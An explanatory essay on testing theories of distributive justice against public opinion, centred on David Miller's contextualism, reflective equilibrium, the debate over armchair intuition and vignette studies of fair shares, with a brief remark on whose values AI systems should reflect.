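# Testing theories of justice against what people think, and whose moral views AI systems should reflect

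## Contextualism about justice and how it could be tested

Distributive justice is the part of political philosophy about how a group ought to divide money, jobs, medical care, rights and burdens among people who all have some claim on them. Philosophers have proposed many theories of it, and they disagree about what evidence a theory should fit. Some count the beliefs and practices of ordinary people as part of that evidence. The leading example is David Miller, a political theorist at Oxford, who thinks that people already judge fairness by the relationship between those who share, and that a good theory should have the same basis.

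Suppose that two parents have a few thousand pounds to spend on their children, and one child needs a hearing aid. The hearing aid comes first, and it would be strange to ask which child had done more to earn the money. If a small firm had the same sum to spend on bonuses, people would usually think that whoever brought in more business should get more, and it would be strange to give most of it to the employee with the largest medical bills. Each adult citizen gets one vote, and no one gets a second for being ill or working hard.

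These answers draw on need, desert and equality. Distributing by need gives more to people who lack something they cannot reasonably do without. Distributing by desert matches shares to what people have contributed or achieved. Distributing equally gives everyone the same share. Each idea is harder to define than these summaries suggest. For example, Miller (2020), in *Needs-Based Justice*, asks whether the neediest person should always have first claim on the available resources or whether shares should rise in proportion to need, since the two rules can divide the same budget quite differently.

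### Universalism and contextualism

*Two ways to think about justice* (Miller 2002, reprinted in *Justice for Earthlings*, 2013) contrasts universalism with contextualism. Universalists hold that the same basic principles apply wherever a question of justice arises. Contextualists hold that which principle applies depends on who is distributing what to whom, and in what circumstances. A contextualist theory therefore has the form "in context C1, principle P1; in context C2, principle P2", and so on, with no master principle underlying them.

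Universalists can accept that the same principle of justice may require different arrangements in different societies. Someone who believes in equality of resources might favour private ownership and an auction in a modern economy, but equal access to common land in a society with little technology. John Rawls's difference principle, which permits inequalities of income and wealth only where they most benefit the worst off, could justify a very equal society or a very unequal one, depending on how incentives work in each. A universalist can also hold several principles and weigh them against each other, provided she weighs the same ones every time.

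Contextualism also differs from relativism, though critics often suspect that it amounts to the same thing. The contextualist says that principle P1 is right in context C1 wherever C1 occurs, so a society that follows a different principle in C1 is unjust, whatever its members believe. Miller also allows some principles that hold in every context. He thinks everyone must respect everyone else's human rights, but that the duty to supply someone with the means of a decent life depends on one's relationship to them.

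Miller's argument against the universalists begins with their own disagreements. Some define justice by rights, others by desert, others by equality. They also dispute whether to measure people's shares in freedom, welfare or resources, and nobody knows how to settle these disputes, even in principle. Ordinary people's judgements are just as mixed. Miller suggests that people asked how to fill university places will very likely answer "by merit", but would be horrified by the idea of giving out hospital treatment or votes that way. Universalists cannot solve this problem by accepting several principles at once, because people seem to use different principles in different cases rather than weigh one fixed list in every case.

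Miller thinks he can explain both facts together: each theorist generalizes too far from one part of everyday thinking. The rights theorist starts from broken contracts and wrongful imprisonment, where justice plainly is a matter of rights, and concludes that it is always a matter of rights. The desert theorist generalizes in the same way from different cases. This explanation is attractive, but the disagreement among philosophers is weak support for it, since philosophers disagree about nearly everything, including contextualism. Miller's case therefore depends mainly on his claim about ordinary judgement, and at this stage of the argument he is predicting what people would say.

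Universalists can reply by looking for a single principle underneath the variety, as John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick did when they treated the everyday rules of justice as rough guides to the greatest happiness. Miller objects that it is hard to see why one principle should require distribution by need in some circumstances and by desert in others. This seems too quick, since a utilitarian can say that bonuses motivate people who work for the pay, while parents know their children well enough to see where money will do the most good. Miller has a better point about what gives each principle its force. "Fill in your tax return accurately" is obviously an instance of "behave honestly", but "give people what they deserve" and "give people what they need" do not look like instances of some further demand in the same way.

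Another reply to contextualism is to narrow what counts as justice. Some libertarians say that justice means respect for rights, and that helping the needy is admirable but belongs to a different part of morality. Some egalitarians say that paying people for performance is a concession to incentives and has nothing to do with justice. Miller answers that people are equally confident in calling it unjust to violate rights, neglect the needy or leave performance unrewarded, and that a philosopher who wants to overrule them needs a reason independent of the theory he is defending. A more modest universalist might follow Rawls and apply the theory only to a society's "basic structure", the coercive institutions that largely fix people's life chances, leaving friendships and voluntary associations to their own rules. But this concedes most of what the contextualist claims.

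### Relationships, goods and the idea of fit

Miller set out his version of contextualism in *Principles of Social Justice* (1999). In *Are the people thinking what Miller's thinking?*, Ulas (2018) calls it the "principle-to-context framework". In a solidaristic community, whose members share an identity and feel bound to look after one another, the principle of justice is need. The family is the clearest example, and Miller also includes the nation. In an instrumental association, such as a firm or market, people cooperate because each benefits, and the principle is desert. When people relate to one another as citizens of a state, the principle is equality.

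Most people stand in several of these relationships at once, sometimes with the same person. Miller discusses surveys that asked whether an employee may use his influence to get a relative a job. Respondents disagreed, and Ulas reports that Miller interprets this as a disagreement about whether the family or the firm comes first. Miller offers no formula for ranking the contexts, and he doubts that there is a standpoint outside all our relationships from which to settle such conflicts. He asks only that a theory make clear what the choice is.

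Miller says that a principle of justice is "fitting" or "appropriate" to a type of relationship, and he explains what he means in his reply to four critics in Baderin, Busen and colleagues (2018), *Who cares what the people think?*. He compares the link to the way we respond to rudeness, where some reactions suit the offence and others do not, though we could not prove this to someone who failed to see it. The link is not a matter of definition, because one can say what a firm is without mentioning desert. Nor is it an entailment, because there is no contradiction in a firm that pays everyone according to need. If someone cannot understand why scarce university places should go to the ablest applicants, Miller concedes that one can only tell her more about what the places are for or what counts as merit, or point to similar cases that she does grasp.

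The philosopher Axel Honneth objects that one cannot describe these relationships without already using the norms of justice that are supposed to fit them, which would make the link between relationships and principles trivial. Miller answers that a full description of a solidaristic group will mention norms, such as the concern members owe each other, without mentioning principles of justice. This answer works for families but less clearly for citizenship, because equal standing is close to being part of what "citizenship" means, so a principle of equal rights adds little.

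Michael Walzer's *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the other well-known contextualist theory, sorts cases by the good that people are dividing. On Walzer's account, the members of a society share an understanding of what goods such as medical care, political power and education are for, and this social meaning determines how each good should be distributed. The hearing aid and the bonus pool show how the two theories differ. People are dividing money in both cases and only their relationship differs, so Miller can readily explain why the rule changes. Walzer would have to say that money has a different social meaning in a family than at work.

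Votes and hospital treatment raise a matching problem for Miller. Both go to the same fellow citizens, yet hardly anyone would distribute them by the same rule. He can say that citizens also form a national community and that care for the sick falls under this communal tie. But then he needs a way to tell which tie applies without looking at which principle people use.

### Considered judgements and reflective equilibrium

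The usual method for getting from judgements like these to a theory comes from Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with her considered judgements, which are verdicts on particular practices or institutions that she holds with confidence and that do not come from strong emotion, self-interest or the theory under test. She then looks for a principle that would account for them. Where the principle conflicts with a judgement, she can amend the principle or, if it explains enough of her other judgements, drop the judgement. She continues, bringing in her wider beliefs about people and society, until her principles, judgements and beliefs cohere. Rawls called that condition reflective equilibrium.

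Suppose someone is sure that the hearing aid comes first and that the best salesman should get the best bonus. She sets aside her opinion of her own bonus. The principle "distribute by desert" fits her judgment about the salesman but not her judgment about the hearing aid. She won't give up the second judgment, so she narrows the principle to people who work together for pay. Then she thinks of a saleswoman whose figures fell during chemotherapy. If she wants to protect that woman's bonus, she may decide that need counts in firms after all, or that colleagues of twenty years have become something closer to a community. A change in her background beliefs could also make her revise her views. For example, she may abandon desert altogether if she becomes convinced that nobody is responsible for how hard they work.

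This procedure does not in itself favour contextualism, because the result depends on the judgements that go in. A philosopher can carry it out alone, but Miller wants to include the public's judgements, partly because he distrusts the armchair method, in which philosophers test theories against their own intuitions. He also argues that a theory of justice, unlike a theory of political morality in general, has to respect the distinctions people draw between what is a matter of justice and what is not. And he wants principles that people could be moved to act on, which they are very unlikely to be if the theory has no basis in what they already think. He allows that opinions about particular institutions, such as the distribution of income under capitalism, might change a lot, but he assumes that the underlying principles are stable. Alice Baderin, one of the critics in the 2018 exchange,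 disputes this assumption with evidence from moral psychology.

### What the theory predicts

Miller calls ordinary people "practising contextualists". He claims that their judgements about justice vary with the relationship between the people involved in the way his theory says they should, even if they hold no theory themselves or couldn't state one. If he is right, a person who divides money among workmates by output will move towards dividing it by need when she learns that they live as a close community, and will insist on equal shares when the question is what rights they have as citizens. The prediction is that the same person's judgements will change, and that they will change in these particular directions.

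Several findings would count against contextualism. People might apply one favourite principle everywhere, so that an egalitarian, for example, would divide a bonus pool as equally as votes. They might change principles with the type of good and ignore the relationship, which would support Walzer's view. They might show the opposite pattern to the one contextualism predicts, rewarding achievement at home and relieving need at work. Or they might agree about what kind of group it is but disagree about which principle suits it. Miller accepts this last risk. He says contextualism relies on enough agreement about which contexts call for which principles, and would collapse without it.

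One result has already led Miller to adjust his theory. In experiments where subjects learn how well others have performed at a task and then divide resources among them, the theory predicts division according to desert, because the recipients have only an instrumental tie. Subjects do tend to divide that way, but with some pull towards equal shares. In his reply to Baderin and colleagues, Miller suggests that equality sometimes matters in itself and sometimes serves as a convenient default. An equal split is simple, protects whoever makes it from a charge of favouritism, and limits how unfair the outcome can be when nobody knows who deserves what. Two acquaintances who halve a restaurant bill do so to save trouble, though strictly it would be fairer for each to pay for what they ate. A couple may halve it because sharing equally expresses the kind of relationship they have.

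The adjustment is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to test. Researchers who can count unequal shares in a firm as desert and equal shares as a default can fit the theory to almost any result. The theory stays testable only if default equality has a distinctive pattern, namely that it should fade once people can easily get reliable information about who did what and have no reason to fear being accused of bias. Researchers must also classify the relationship independently of how the group divided the shares. If they infer from a desert-based split that the group must have been instrumental, the prediction cannot fail.

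Even if such a test found a perfect match between relationships and principles, the result would not count against a utilitarian of Mill's sort, who also expects the rule to change from families to firms. To distinguish that view from Miller's, researchers would have to find out why people chose as they did, including whether they saw desert as a reason in its own right or as a means to something else.

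### From what people judge to what is just

Even if every study came out as Miller hopes, the results would show only that people are practising contextualists, not that firms ought to pay by desert or that families ought to put need first. Miller recognises this in *Principles of Social Justice*, where he says that we must establish "more than a merely empirical connection" between a relationship and its principle. He intends the idea of fit to supply the rest. The philosopher proposes that desert is fitting among business partners, and the evidence then shows whether this intuition is widely shared or peculiar to his class or profession.

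Miller goes further and says that a whole society could fail to recognise the right principle for one of its relationships and be, to that extent, "radically unjust". Ulas finds this hard to reconcile with Miller's doubts about philosophers who depart radically from public opinion. If the public rejected Miller's framework, it is unclear whether he should abandon a theory he finds fitting or keep it without public support. Ulas suggests that Miller could reply that a critic can tell a society it has gone wrong in one context by appealing to what it gets right in others. This reply would allow criticism of isolated mistakes, but it would not help a critic who thinks that a society has misunderstood justice entirely.

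In *Justice in context*, the most sustained assessment of the approach as a whole, Buckley (2012) argues that contextualism needs a justified way of saying what the context is. Without one, disputes about principles become disputes about how to describe the situation. For example, two people who disagree about what rich countries owe to poor ones may in fact disagree about whether poverty has domestic causes or comes from the rules of world trade, and each will pick the context that suits their view. Buckley also doubts that evidence about existing beliefs can tell us which principles people could come to accept. In the American South before 1865, prevailing beliefs ruled out emancipation but were no argument against it. This example is less damaging than it looks, because Rawls's filter would exclude a slaveholder's self-interested verdict on slavery, and the beliefs Buckley describes can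 count as those of "Southern Americans" only if one leaves out the enslaved. It still shows that the results of such a test depend heavily on whose judgements are counted.

Buckley then tries to repair the theory by looking at how people's claims to resources arise. He distinguishes goods that already exist and pass to people who had no part in making them, goods that people produce together under shared rules, and burdens that one group imposes on another. For example, the Himalayan glaciers, a source of fresh water for more than a billion people, are melting. If the cause were natural, the question would be who needs help and who can give it. If the cause is other people's emissions, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change concluded, those who burn fossil fuels have a debt to pay, perhaps through a carbon tax. Here the facts do narrow down the kind of principle that could apply,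 and we can see this without consulting public opinion.

But this repair fails when contexts conflict. When fellow citizens cooperate fairly with each other but their industry harms people abroad, one principle governs what they owe each other and another governs what they owe foreigners, and no broader context determines which comes first. Miller ranks such duties by appeal to basic human rights, which he defends on the basis of human needs rather than any particular relationship. Buckley concludes that contextualism cannot stand alone and would work better as part of a theory like Rawls's, which develops principles for one subject at a time. This is a fair criticism of contextualism as a complete theory of justice, but it does not refute the psychological claim, because people can judge by context without having a settled way to rank contexts.

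A developer who wants an AI system to follow public values faces the same question. Surveys can show how people think the system should behave, and whether their answers change between, say, advising a family and screening job applicants. Whether the system ought to behave that way is a separate question, and the developer needs a reason beyond the survey to treat the answers as a standard.

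## Armchair intuition and the case for consulting the public

Reflective equilibrium requires judgements, and most philosophers use their own. They imagine cases, notice what strikes them as fair, and adjust their principles to fit.

Suppose a philosopher imagines two fruit pickers who work equally hard for the same hours, though one is stronger and fills twice as many baskets. It seems unfair to the philosopher to pay the stronger picker double, so she concludes that pay should follow effort. Next she imagines a builder who works hard for months on a wall that falls down. Effort alone no longer seems enough, so she revises the principle to reward effort that produces something useful. Colleagues may suggest harder cases when she presents her paper, but she never finds out what fruit pickers, builders or anyone else outside philosophy would say.

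Miller calls the assumption behind this procedure the "Armchair View". On this view, a philosopher already has what she needs to work out what justice is, simply because she is a competent speaker of the language. Miller attacks the view in "Justice beyond the Armchair", his contribution to the 2018 exchange in Baderin and colleagues, and again in a later chapter.

### Miller's complaints about the armchair

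He first complains that philosophers' armchair intuitions about justice conflict. If one philosopher reports that justice plainly means equality and another that it plainly means desert, a third who consults her own intuition only adds another opinion. Philosophers' disagreement supports this complaint better than it supports contextualism. If intuition were a reliable guide to justice, the people with the most practice at using it should agree more than they do.

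Consulting the public helps only if the public disagrees less than philosophers do. Miller thinks the public must agree about a good deal, because people who meant entirely different things by "justice" could not go on arguing about it. But people can argue about justice while agreeing on very little. Two people can argue about fair pay, for example, if they both think that justice forbids arbitrary distinctions, even if they have opposite views on which distinctions are arbitrary. Rawls made this point when he distinguished the concept of justice, which people share, from their conceptions of it, which differ.

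Miller also complains that philosophers are socially unrepresentative. He cites figures from the United States in 1999, when 80 per cent of philosophers described themselves as liberal and 5 per cent as conservative, compared with 18 and 37 per cent of the general public. These figures are old, cover one country, and record political labels rather than opinions about need or desert. Philosophers' views can also be unusual without being wrong, just as doctors have unusual views about medicine that nobody would correct by taking a poll.

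Miller, in *Doing Political Philosophy* (2022), anticipates the comparison with experts. He grants that academics may know more than most people about current political issues, but sees no obvious reason to think their underlying political beliefs are sounder, partly because they may rarely have to defend them against rival views. This seems right, but it gives philosophers a reason only to check their intuitions against those of people unlike themselves, not to defer to those people. A survey of politically like-minded students would therefore be a poor check.

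The last complaint is that the theories philosophers already hold shape their intuitions. Miller's example is desert, which most people treat as central to fair distribution but few political philosophers treat as fundamental. He suspects that many philosophers first decided that nobody is responsible for their actions in the way desert requires, and then stopped finding it intuitive that the better worker should get more. They might be right about responsibility, but letting that conclusion shape their intuitions is like adjusting data to save a hypothesis. They should first honestly record the intuitions that conflict with it, and reach the conclusion at the end of the enquiry.

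This problem is the most damaging of the three because the armchair philosopher can't detect it. Her data are her own reactions, and she can't recover the ones she would have had before she read the literature. But she can ask someone who has never heard of the debate about free will how the case looks to them.

### What stays in the armchair

Miller thinks a researcher needs some idea of what she is looking for, rather than letting the public dictate a theory, because people use the language of justice loosely. He gives the example of someone who says that police officers deserve more than shop assistants, and then explains that otherwise nobody would join the police. A philosopher would call the first remark a claim about desert and the second a claim about incentives, but the speaker may not distinguish them. People's opinions about pay may also just follow the pay differences they already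 see around them.

The philosopher therefore starts with an "embryonic theory", a sketch of which principles people use and where, and uses it to sort their answers. Miller compares this to ordinary science, in which a hypothesis determines what will count as confirming or refuting it. It matters that the findings can go against the theory, as they did when people's tendency to favour equal shares led him to add equality as a default.

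As with classifying relationships, the researcher has to decide beforehand which answers count as being about desert and which about incentives. In the police example, a helpful follow-up question would be whether the police should still earn more if plenty of people would join at the lower wage.

### Two reasons to consult the public

One of Miller's reasons for consulting the public is theoretical and follows from these complaints. Other people's judgements help a philosopher tell whether her own are considered judgements or products of her theory and her social circle. If almost everyone outside her department thinks, unlike her, that the stronger fruit picker should earn more, she learns that her starting point is unusual and ought to ask where it came from.

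An obvious objection is that the public reasons badly. People answer the same question differently depending on whether the options are described as lives saved or lives lost. They come to want only what they think they can get. When they see someone rewarded, they tend to credit him with qualities that would make him deserve it. Miller accepts all of this but replies that philosophers do the same, since working in a university doesn't make anyone immune to framing effects. He recommends taking neither group's intuitions at face value. If a researcher suspects that people accept big pay gaps only because they can't imagine a working economy without them, she can describe such an economy and ask them again.

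The reply treats the philosopher's and the public's intuitions alike, but it doesn't make either reliable. If the same framing misleads both, their agreement isn't evidence that they're right. Consulting the public guards best against errors that philosophers make and other people don't, and the desert example is the clearest of these.

Miller's other, practical reason is that principles of justice should be able to move people to act. He draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams, who held that a state must be able to offer the people it coerces a justification they could accept. Whether they could accept a justification depends partly on what they already believe. A modern liberal society could become a theocracy only through long and forcible religious indoctrination, so on Miller's view a philosopher who recommends theocracy to such a society has not made a political proposal.

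Miller applies the same test to a more appealing ideal. The Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen defended socialism by comparing it to a camping trip, on which friends pool their equipment and nobody charges for cooking. Miller agrees that small communities have lived like this, usually with a strong common purpose and members who watched one another's behaviour closely. But attempts to impose this way of life on a whole modern society took coercion on a terrible scale, as in China's Great Leap Forward. Miller concludes that Cohen's ideal is not a legitimate proposal for the citizens of a large state.

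Cohen could accept every fact in this argument and still say that the camping trip shows what justice is, and that large societies can't achieve it. Miller thinks a philosophy that only measures how far the world falls short is "lamentation". His objection is that such a philosophy isn't useful, but its principles may still be true. The practical reason works for anyone who already agrees that principles of justice must be able to guide action here and now.

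The test is what people could come to accept, so it may allow conclusions far from what they say in a survey. Miller gives the example of inheritance. People in liberal societies firmly believe that success should not depend on who your parents were, and just as firmly that parents may leave their children whatever they have fairly earned. These beliefs conflict, because inherited money buys opportunities. A philosopher could resolve the conflict by restricting inheritance until it no longer affects people's chances much, by weakening the ideal of equal opportunity, or by giving every young adult a modest grant to offset what others inherit.

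Miller says that any such theory would still reflect popular belief, because it would keep both convictions. But the options would produce very different societies. Popular belief rules out theories that leave out either conviction, but it doesn't settle which of the remaining theories to adopt, so the philosopher has to defend her choice with ordinary philosophical argument.

### Evidence of justice, or part of what makes it

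This section has so far left open how opinion bears on justice. On the epistemic view, what is just does not depend on what people think, but their beliefs are evidence of it, as guesses at a fair are evidence of how many sweets are in the jar. On the constitutive view, people's beliefs, once suitably corrected, help to make a principle the right one, as votes in an election make someone the winner.

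The political theorist Adam Swift accepts that philosophers have reasons to study public opinion but rejects the constitutive view. He objects that it confuses what "justice" means in current debate, which a survey can establish, with what justice really means. On the second question, he says in a passage quoted in Baderin and colleagues, it is "a mistake to give public opinion any deeper or more constitutive role". He also objects that the constitutive view makes justice a matter of convention. If a principle is right because people hold it, it would stop being right when they changed their minds.

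Thomas Schramme, another contributor to the exchange, replies that the first objection assumes what is in dispute, that there is a correct account of justice apart from anyone's evaluations. He notes that Cohen, who believed in such an account, admitted that he held his egalitarian views because of his upbringing, and that a different upbringing might have given him less radical views with equally good credentials. If so, there may be a truth about justice, but it is hard to see how a philosopher in an armchair would know she had found it. This is a difficulty for Cohen, but it doesn't establish the constitutive view. Someone could just as well respond by looking for better evidence or by being less confident.

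Miller's own position is hard to classify. His complaints about bias are epistemic, since an intuition can be biased only if there is something for it to get wrong. He also says that philosophers who disagree with lay people's firm convictions should seriously consider that they themselves are wrong. Yet he rejects what he calls the "Transcendent Truth" view, on which justice is the same for the ancient Egyptians as for us, whatever either believes. Alice Baderin reads the main line of his argument as constitutive. He seems to want the public to confirm a theory of justice without there being any fact independent of the public for the theory to match.

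### Why correct opinion at all?

Even on the constitutive reading, Miller doesn't count every opinion. In *Principles of Social Justice* he says the philosopher should adjust people's beliefs for factual error, faulty inference and the distorting effect of self-interest. If someone thinks nurses should earn less than porters because she believes nursing takes no training, her opinion rests on a mistake, and we should ask what she would think without it. If she is a porter herself, self-interest may also be distorting her view.

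An argument by the philosopher David Enoch, which Baderin applies to Miller, makes these corrections puzzling. You have a reason to keep a good battery in your watch because a weak one can make it show the wrong time. If the time simply were whatever your watch showed, no reading could be wrong, and a dying battery would no longer matter. In the same way, it makes sense to correct opinions if justice is independent of them and we want them to track it. If opinion makes justice what it is, we need some other reason to prefer the corrected version to the original.

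Miller partly answers this when he says the corrections remove defects that are "already commonly understood to produce erroneous beliefs". The woman who underrates nurses would withdraw her opinion if she learned how long they train, so we are correcting her by her own standards. Elections suggest a second answer. There is no independent fact about who ought to win, but officials still throw out ballots cast under threat because they don't express the voters' choices.

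So there can be reasons for correction other than tracking an independent truth, and Enoch's watch example doesn't show otherwise. But the election officials rely on a value, respect for the voter's choice, that they did not get by counting votes. Miller would likewise need to explain why informed and impartial opinion has an authority that ignorant and selfish opinion lacks. If he answers that people think so, we can ask whether that opinion also needs correcting. If he answers that impartiality is part of justice, he has at least one principle that did not come from public opinion. He has tried to avoid this choice by appealing to people's own deeper principles, but Baderin doubts that they are deeper.

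Schramme divides the possible corrections to people's beliefs into two kinds. A formal check concerns how someone came to hold a belief, for example whether anyone forced it on her. He also counts some factual mistakes as formal, such as those of a man who thinks it wrong to hurt any creature that can suffer but believes that guinea pigs cannot. A substantive check rejects a belief for its content. Someone who wants to learn what people think can safely use formal checks, but each substantive check partly replaces people's views with the ones the theorist would like them to hold.

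Self-interest is hard to classify because a check for it can be formal or substantive. The check is formal if we discount a surgeon's view that surgeons should earn more, on the grounds that she would gain from it, but count the same view when a cleaner holds it. Rejecting every purely selfish principle of distribution, whoever holds it, is a substantive check, and Schramme himself gives this as an example.

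Schramme also sees a substantive check in Miller's requirement that a principle fit the relationship between the people involved. On this view, people who wanted to distribute medical treatment by desert would have misunderstood the relationship behind health care. Schramme thinks this check is acceptable so long as the relationship only rules out some principles and leaves people to choose among the rest. If it left only one, there would be no need to consult the public. Miller often writes as though each relationship had one right principle, and to that extent his theory gives the public a smaller role than Schramme supposes.

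Go (2023), in *Facts, principles, and global justice*, argues that any filter will fail. He imagines a public that opposes equal opportunity for women in senior jobs because it believes that women cope badly with stress. Miller can easily answer this example, because the belief is false and a factual correction removes it. Go's stronger argument is that someone has to decide what counts as undue influence or bias, and that this decision is partly a moral one. For instance, racism and colonial history have shaped many opinions about immigration, so a filter strict enough to keep out prejudice might discard most of them.

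### A society that endorses slavery

The hard case for this approach is a society in which nearly everyone, including the enslaved, says that slavery is just. Miller's corrections help more here than critics tend to acknowledge. Defenders of slavery have usually claimed, falsely, that the people they enslaved could not run their own lives. Some inferred this from enslaved people's lack of education, though the law kept them uneducated. The correction for self-interest removes the verdicts of owners and of the many others who profit from slavery.

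Miller can discount the acceptance of slavery by enslaved people too, using another idea from Williams. A belief that a form of power is justified does nothing to justify it if people hold the belief only because that same power drilled it into them. This check is formal because it concerns where the belief came from, and it would rule out much of the apparent consent to slavery in any society that has practised it.

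Suppose that some people defend slavery with no factual error or slip in reasoning left to correct. They own no slaves and gain nothing from slavery, they know that the captives are as capable as anyone else, and they sincerely think that an army which spares its prisoners is entitled to their labour for life. On Schramme's account, people's normative beliefs can contain formal errors but not substantive ones, so a philosopher who objects can't say that these people are already wrong. She can only make a proposal, which they may or may not accept.

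A substantive check based on relationships doesn't obviously help, because Miller's principle of equality applies among citizens and this society denies its captives citizenship. He can appeal to human rights, which slavery plainly violates, but in this society he would have to argue for them without public support. Miller leaves open whether a theory supported by evidence from some societies can be used to criticise others that understand justice differently.

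On Cohen's much simpler view, slavery is equally unjust wherever it occurs, and at most we should blame an ancient Egyptian slaveholder less than a modern one. Defenders of the epistemic view of public opinion can agree, since evidence can mislead and here it has misled everyone. Defenders of the constitutive view must either accept that slavery could be just in a sufficiently well-informed and sincere society, or condemn it by a standard that the people did not provide. Few would choose the first option, and the second gives up the claim that corrected opinion is what makes principles right. Public opinion can still be good evidence under either option, but its weight should depend on how reliable it is, and the slave society shows that a whole public can be badly wrong.

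### Do principles rest on facts?

Cohen had a more general argument that bears on the constitutive view, and Go sets out its steps. Suppose you think we ought to keep our promises because people can carry out their projects only if others keep promises to them. This fact supports the principle only if you also think we ought to help people carry out their projects. If you believe that because having projects makes people happy, you must also think we should promote happiness. Each fact supports a principle only in light of a further principle. Cohen held that someone with a clear grasp of her own principles would eventually reach one that doesn't depend on any fact.

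Miller agrees that facts never entail principles, but he thinks facts can support principles in other ways. Evidence can support a conclusion without guaranteeing it. For example, a small bird with an orange breast and white wing-bars in an English garden is very probably a chaffinch. A principle can also presuppose a fact. We don't derive the value of liberty from the fact that human beings can make self-conscious choices, but if they couldn't, there would be no reason to propose that liberty is important.

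Neither reply answers Cohen. As Go points out, the chaffinch example shows one fact supporting another fact, and moral principles have no visible marks comparable to a chaffinch's wing-bars. Cohen himself answered the point about presupposition. "The King of France is bald" presupposes that France has a king, but so does "The King of France is not bald", so the existence of a king is no reason to believe either. Likewise, the principle that we should protect people's choices and the principle that we should suppress them both presuppose that people can choose.

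Go adds that we have to decide which facts matter. Miller defends border controls partly because states need them to deliver social justice at home, while Joseph Carens, who defends open borders, stresses that people's life prospects would be much more equal without border controls. Both could be right about the facts, in which case we could only use a principle to decide which fact should carry more weight. We even need a principle to judge that cooperating in a national economy is relevant to equal opportunity and that having purple as a favourite colour is not.

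Cohen's argument can be applied to public opinion. Suppose someone says that firms should pay by desert because corrected opinion favours it. That is a reason only if justice follows corrected opinion, and defending this further principle by appeal to opinion would be circular. The constitutive view therefore needs a justification that doesn't come from public opinion. Enoch's question led to the same conclusion.

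But Cohen's argument does not threaten contextualism. Even if some principles don't rest on facts, as Cohen claims, there can be more than one of them. "In a firm, distribute by desert" and "in a family, distribute by need" could both be ultimate principles in Cohen's sense, since each is about what to do if a certain relationship exists, and neither depends on whether it does. Miller would dislike this description, because he wants even basic principles to depend on facts about human life, but he could accept it and keep his whole account of need, desert and equality. The argument also doesn't rule out opinion as evidence, because what makes a principle right and how we find out about it are separate questions.

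### Dividing the work between philosopher and public

Philosophers who want evidence from the public still have to decide what to ask for. Baderin (2017), in *Reflective equilibrium*, compares methods by who supplies the general principles, who supplies the judgements about particular cases, and who makes them cohere. In her account, Norman Daniels, who did most to develop reflective equilibrium after Rawls, leaves all three tasks to the individual philosopher. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit, at the other extreme, interviewed people in depth for their book *Disadvantage* (2007) and called their method "public reflective equilibrium".

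| Account | Principles | Judgements about cases | Making them cohere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniels | Philosopher | Philosopher | Philosopher |
| Wolff and de-Shalit | Philosopher and public | Philosopher and public | Philosopher, perhaps with the public |
| Miller | Public | Philosopher | Philosopher |
| Early Rawls | Philosopher | Public | Philosopher |

In the case of the fruit pickers, Daniels's philosopher would consult her own views on the pickers and the principle of effort. Wolff and de-Shalit would describe the principle to pickers and growers, listen to their intuitions and theories, and revise their own view in light of both. Miller would look for the general principle behind what people say about pay. Following the method in an article he wrote twenty years before *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls would have collected other people's verdicts on the pickers and then looked for a principle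 to explain them.

Baderin prefers something close to this last approach. She treats reflective equilibrium as a way of finding moral truths that don't depend on opinion, and she would consult the public only to help find them. She argues that philosophers' judgements about cases are the most likely to be influenced by their own principles, and that people without a theory to protect can supply judgements with less of this bias. She thinks Wolff and de-Shalit ask too much of the public when they also make it a partner in the theorising. She answers the objection that trained philosophers make better judgements by saying that their advantage is not large enough to justify ignoring everyone else.

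Her proposal fits Miller's complaint about desert better than his own practice does. If philosophers' theories bias their reactions to cases, the public's reactions should replace theirs. Yet on her account, Miller takes principles from the public and leaves judgements about cases to the philosopher. He does this because he thinks people's views about specific questions contain more factual mistakes than the general ideas behind them. But a researcher can reduce such mistakes by stating the relevant facts when describing a case. It is much harder to find out which general principle someone holds without asking about cases.

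Wolff and de-Shalit's interviews let people explain themselves and object to the question, which a list of verdicts does not. A picker might say that the pay matters less to her than being able to take a day off when her child is ill, which the philosopher had not thought to ask about. The drawback is that the philosopher may influence the answers. If she explains her theory and the picker comes to agree with it, that may be support for the theory or only a sign that the philosopher was persuasive.

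Experimental political philosophers rely instead on controlled studies, which vary one feature of a case and compare people's answers. Matthew Lindauer argued in 2020 that we should judge a moral or political concept partly by whether it helps solve the practical problems we need it for, and that experiments can test this. On his approach, people's responses show what a concept does when they use it, but philosophers still have to say which problems are worth solving and what would count as a solution. Aurélien Allard and Florian Cova (2023) defend experiments on justice and impartiality as a contribution to political philosophy itself.

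Experiments are well suited to Miller's third correction, the one for self-interest. When a researcher asks people to divide money among strangers and keep none for themselves, she doesn't have to guess how far self-interest has distorted their answers. But her wording still matters, because "What would be just?", "What should happen?" and "What would you do?" are different questions. For example, someone might give the stronger fruit picker double to avoid an argument and still think it unfair.

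## Surveys and vignette studies of fair shares

Few people could state the principle they follow when they judge whether a share is fair, and some who could would instead give whichever answer sounds best. Researchers therefore often use vignette studies, in which they describe a case, ask people what would be fair, and then change the description to see whether the answers change. Much of the survey evidence on whether people judge fairness by context comes from these studies.

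### Changing one detail at a time

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people think employees with children should get larger bonuses. She can't learn this from real bonuses, because employees with children tend to be older and more experienced, and the boss may be rewarding experience. So she writes two descriptions of an employee that are identical except that one mentions two children, and randomly assigns each participant to read one of them. The two groups should be alike on average, so if one gives the employee a larger bonus, the mention of children explains the difference.

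Most studies vary several details at once. Four details with two possible values each and three details with three values each make 2⁴ × 3³ = 432 descriptions, the number in a Swiss study discussed below. To estimate the effect of each detail separately, the researchers picked 72 descriptions in which the details were nearly unrelated to each other. For example, parents were about as common among the lazy employees as among the dedicated ones.

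Miller claims that a person's judgements change from one situation to another, so testing this calls for a within-subject design, where each respondent judges several situations. If one group judged a family and another judged a firm, a difference between their averages would show that the situation matters to some people, but not how many.

### How much need counts

In an early and much-cited study, *On dividing justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) used people's judgments to assess several rules that economists and philosophers had proposed for dividing goods. In their best-known problem, Jones and Smith share 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados. In one version the two men differ in how much of a vitamin they get from the fruit, and in another they differ in how much they like it.

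The rules recommend different divisions if, for example, Jones gets 100 milligrams of the vitamin from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while Smith gets 50 milligrams from each grapefruit or avocado.

| Division | Jones's vitamin | Smith's vitamin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each gets 6 grapefruit and 6 avocados | 600 mg | 600 mg | 1,200 mg |
| Jones gets 6 grapefruit, Smith gets the rest | 600 mg | 900 mg | 1,500 mg |
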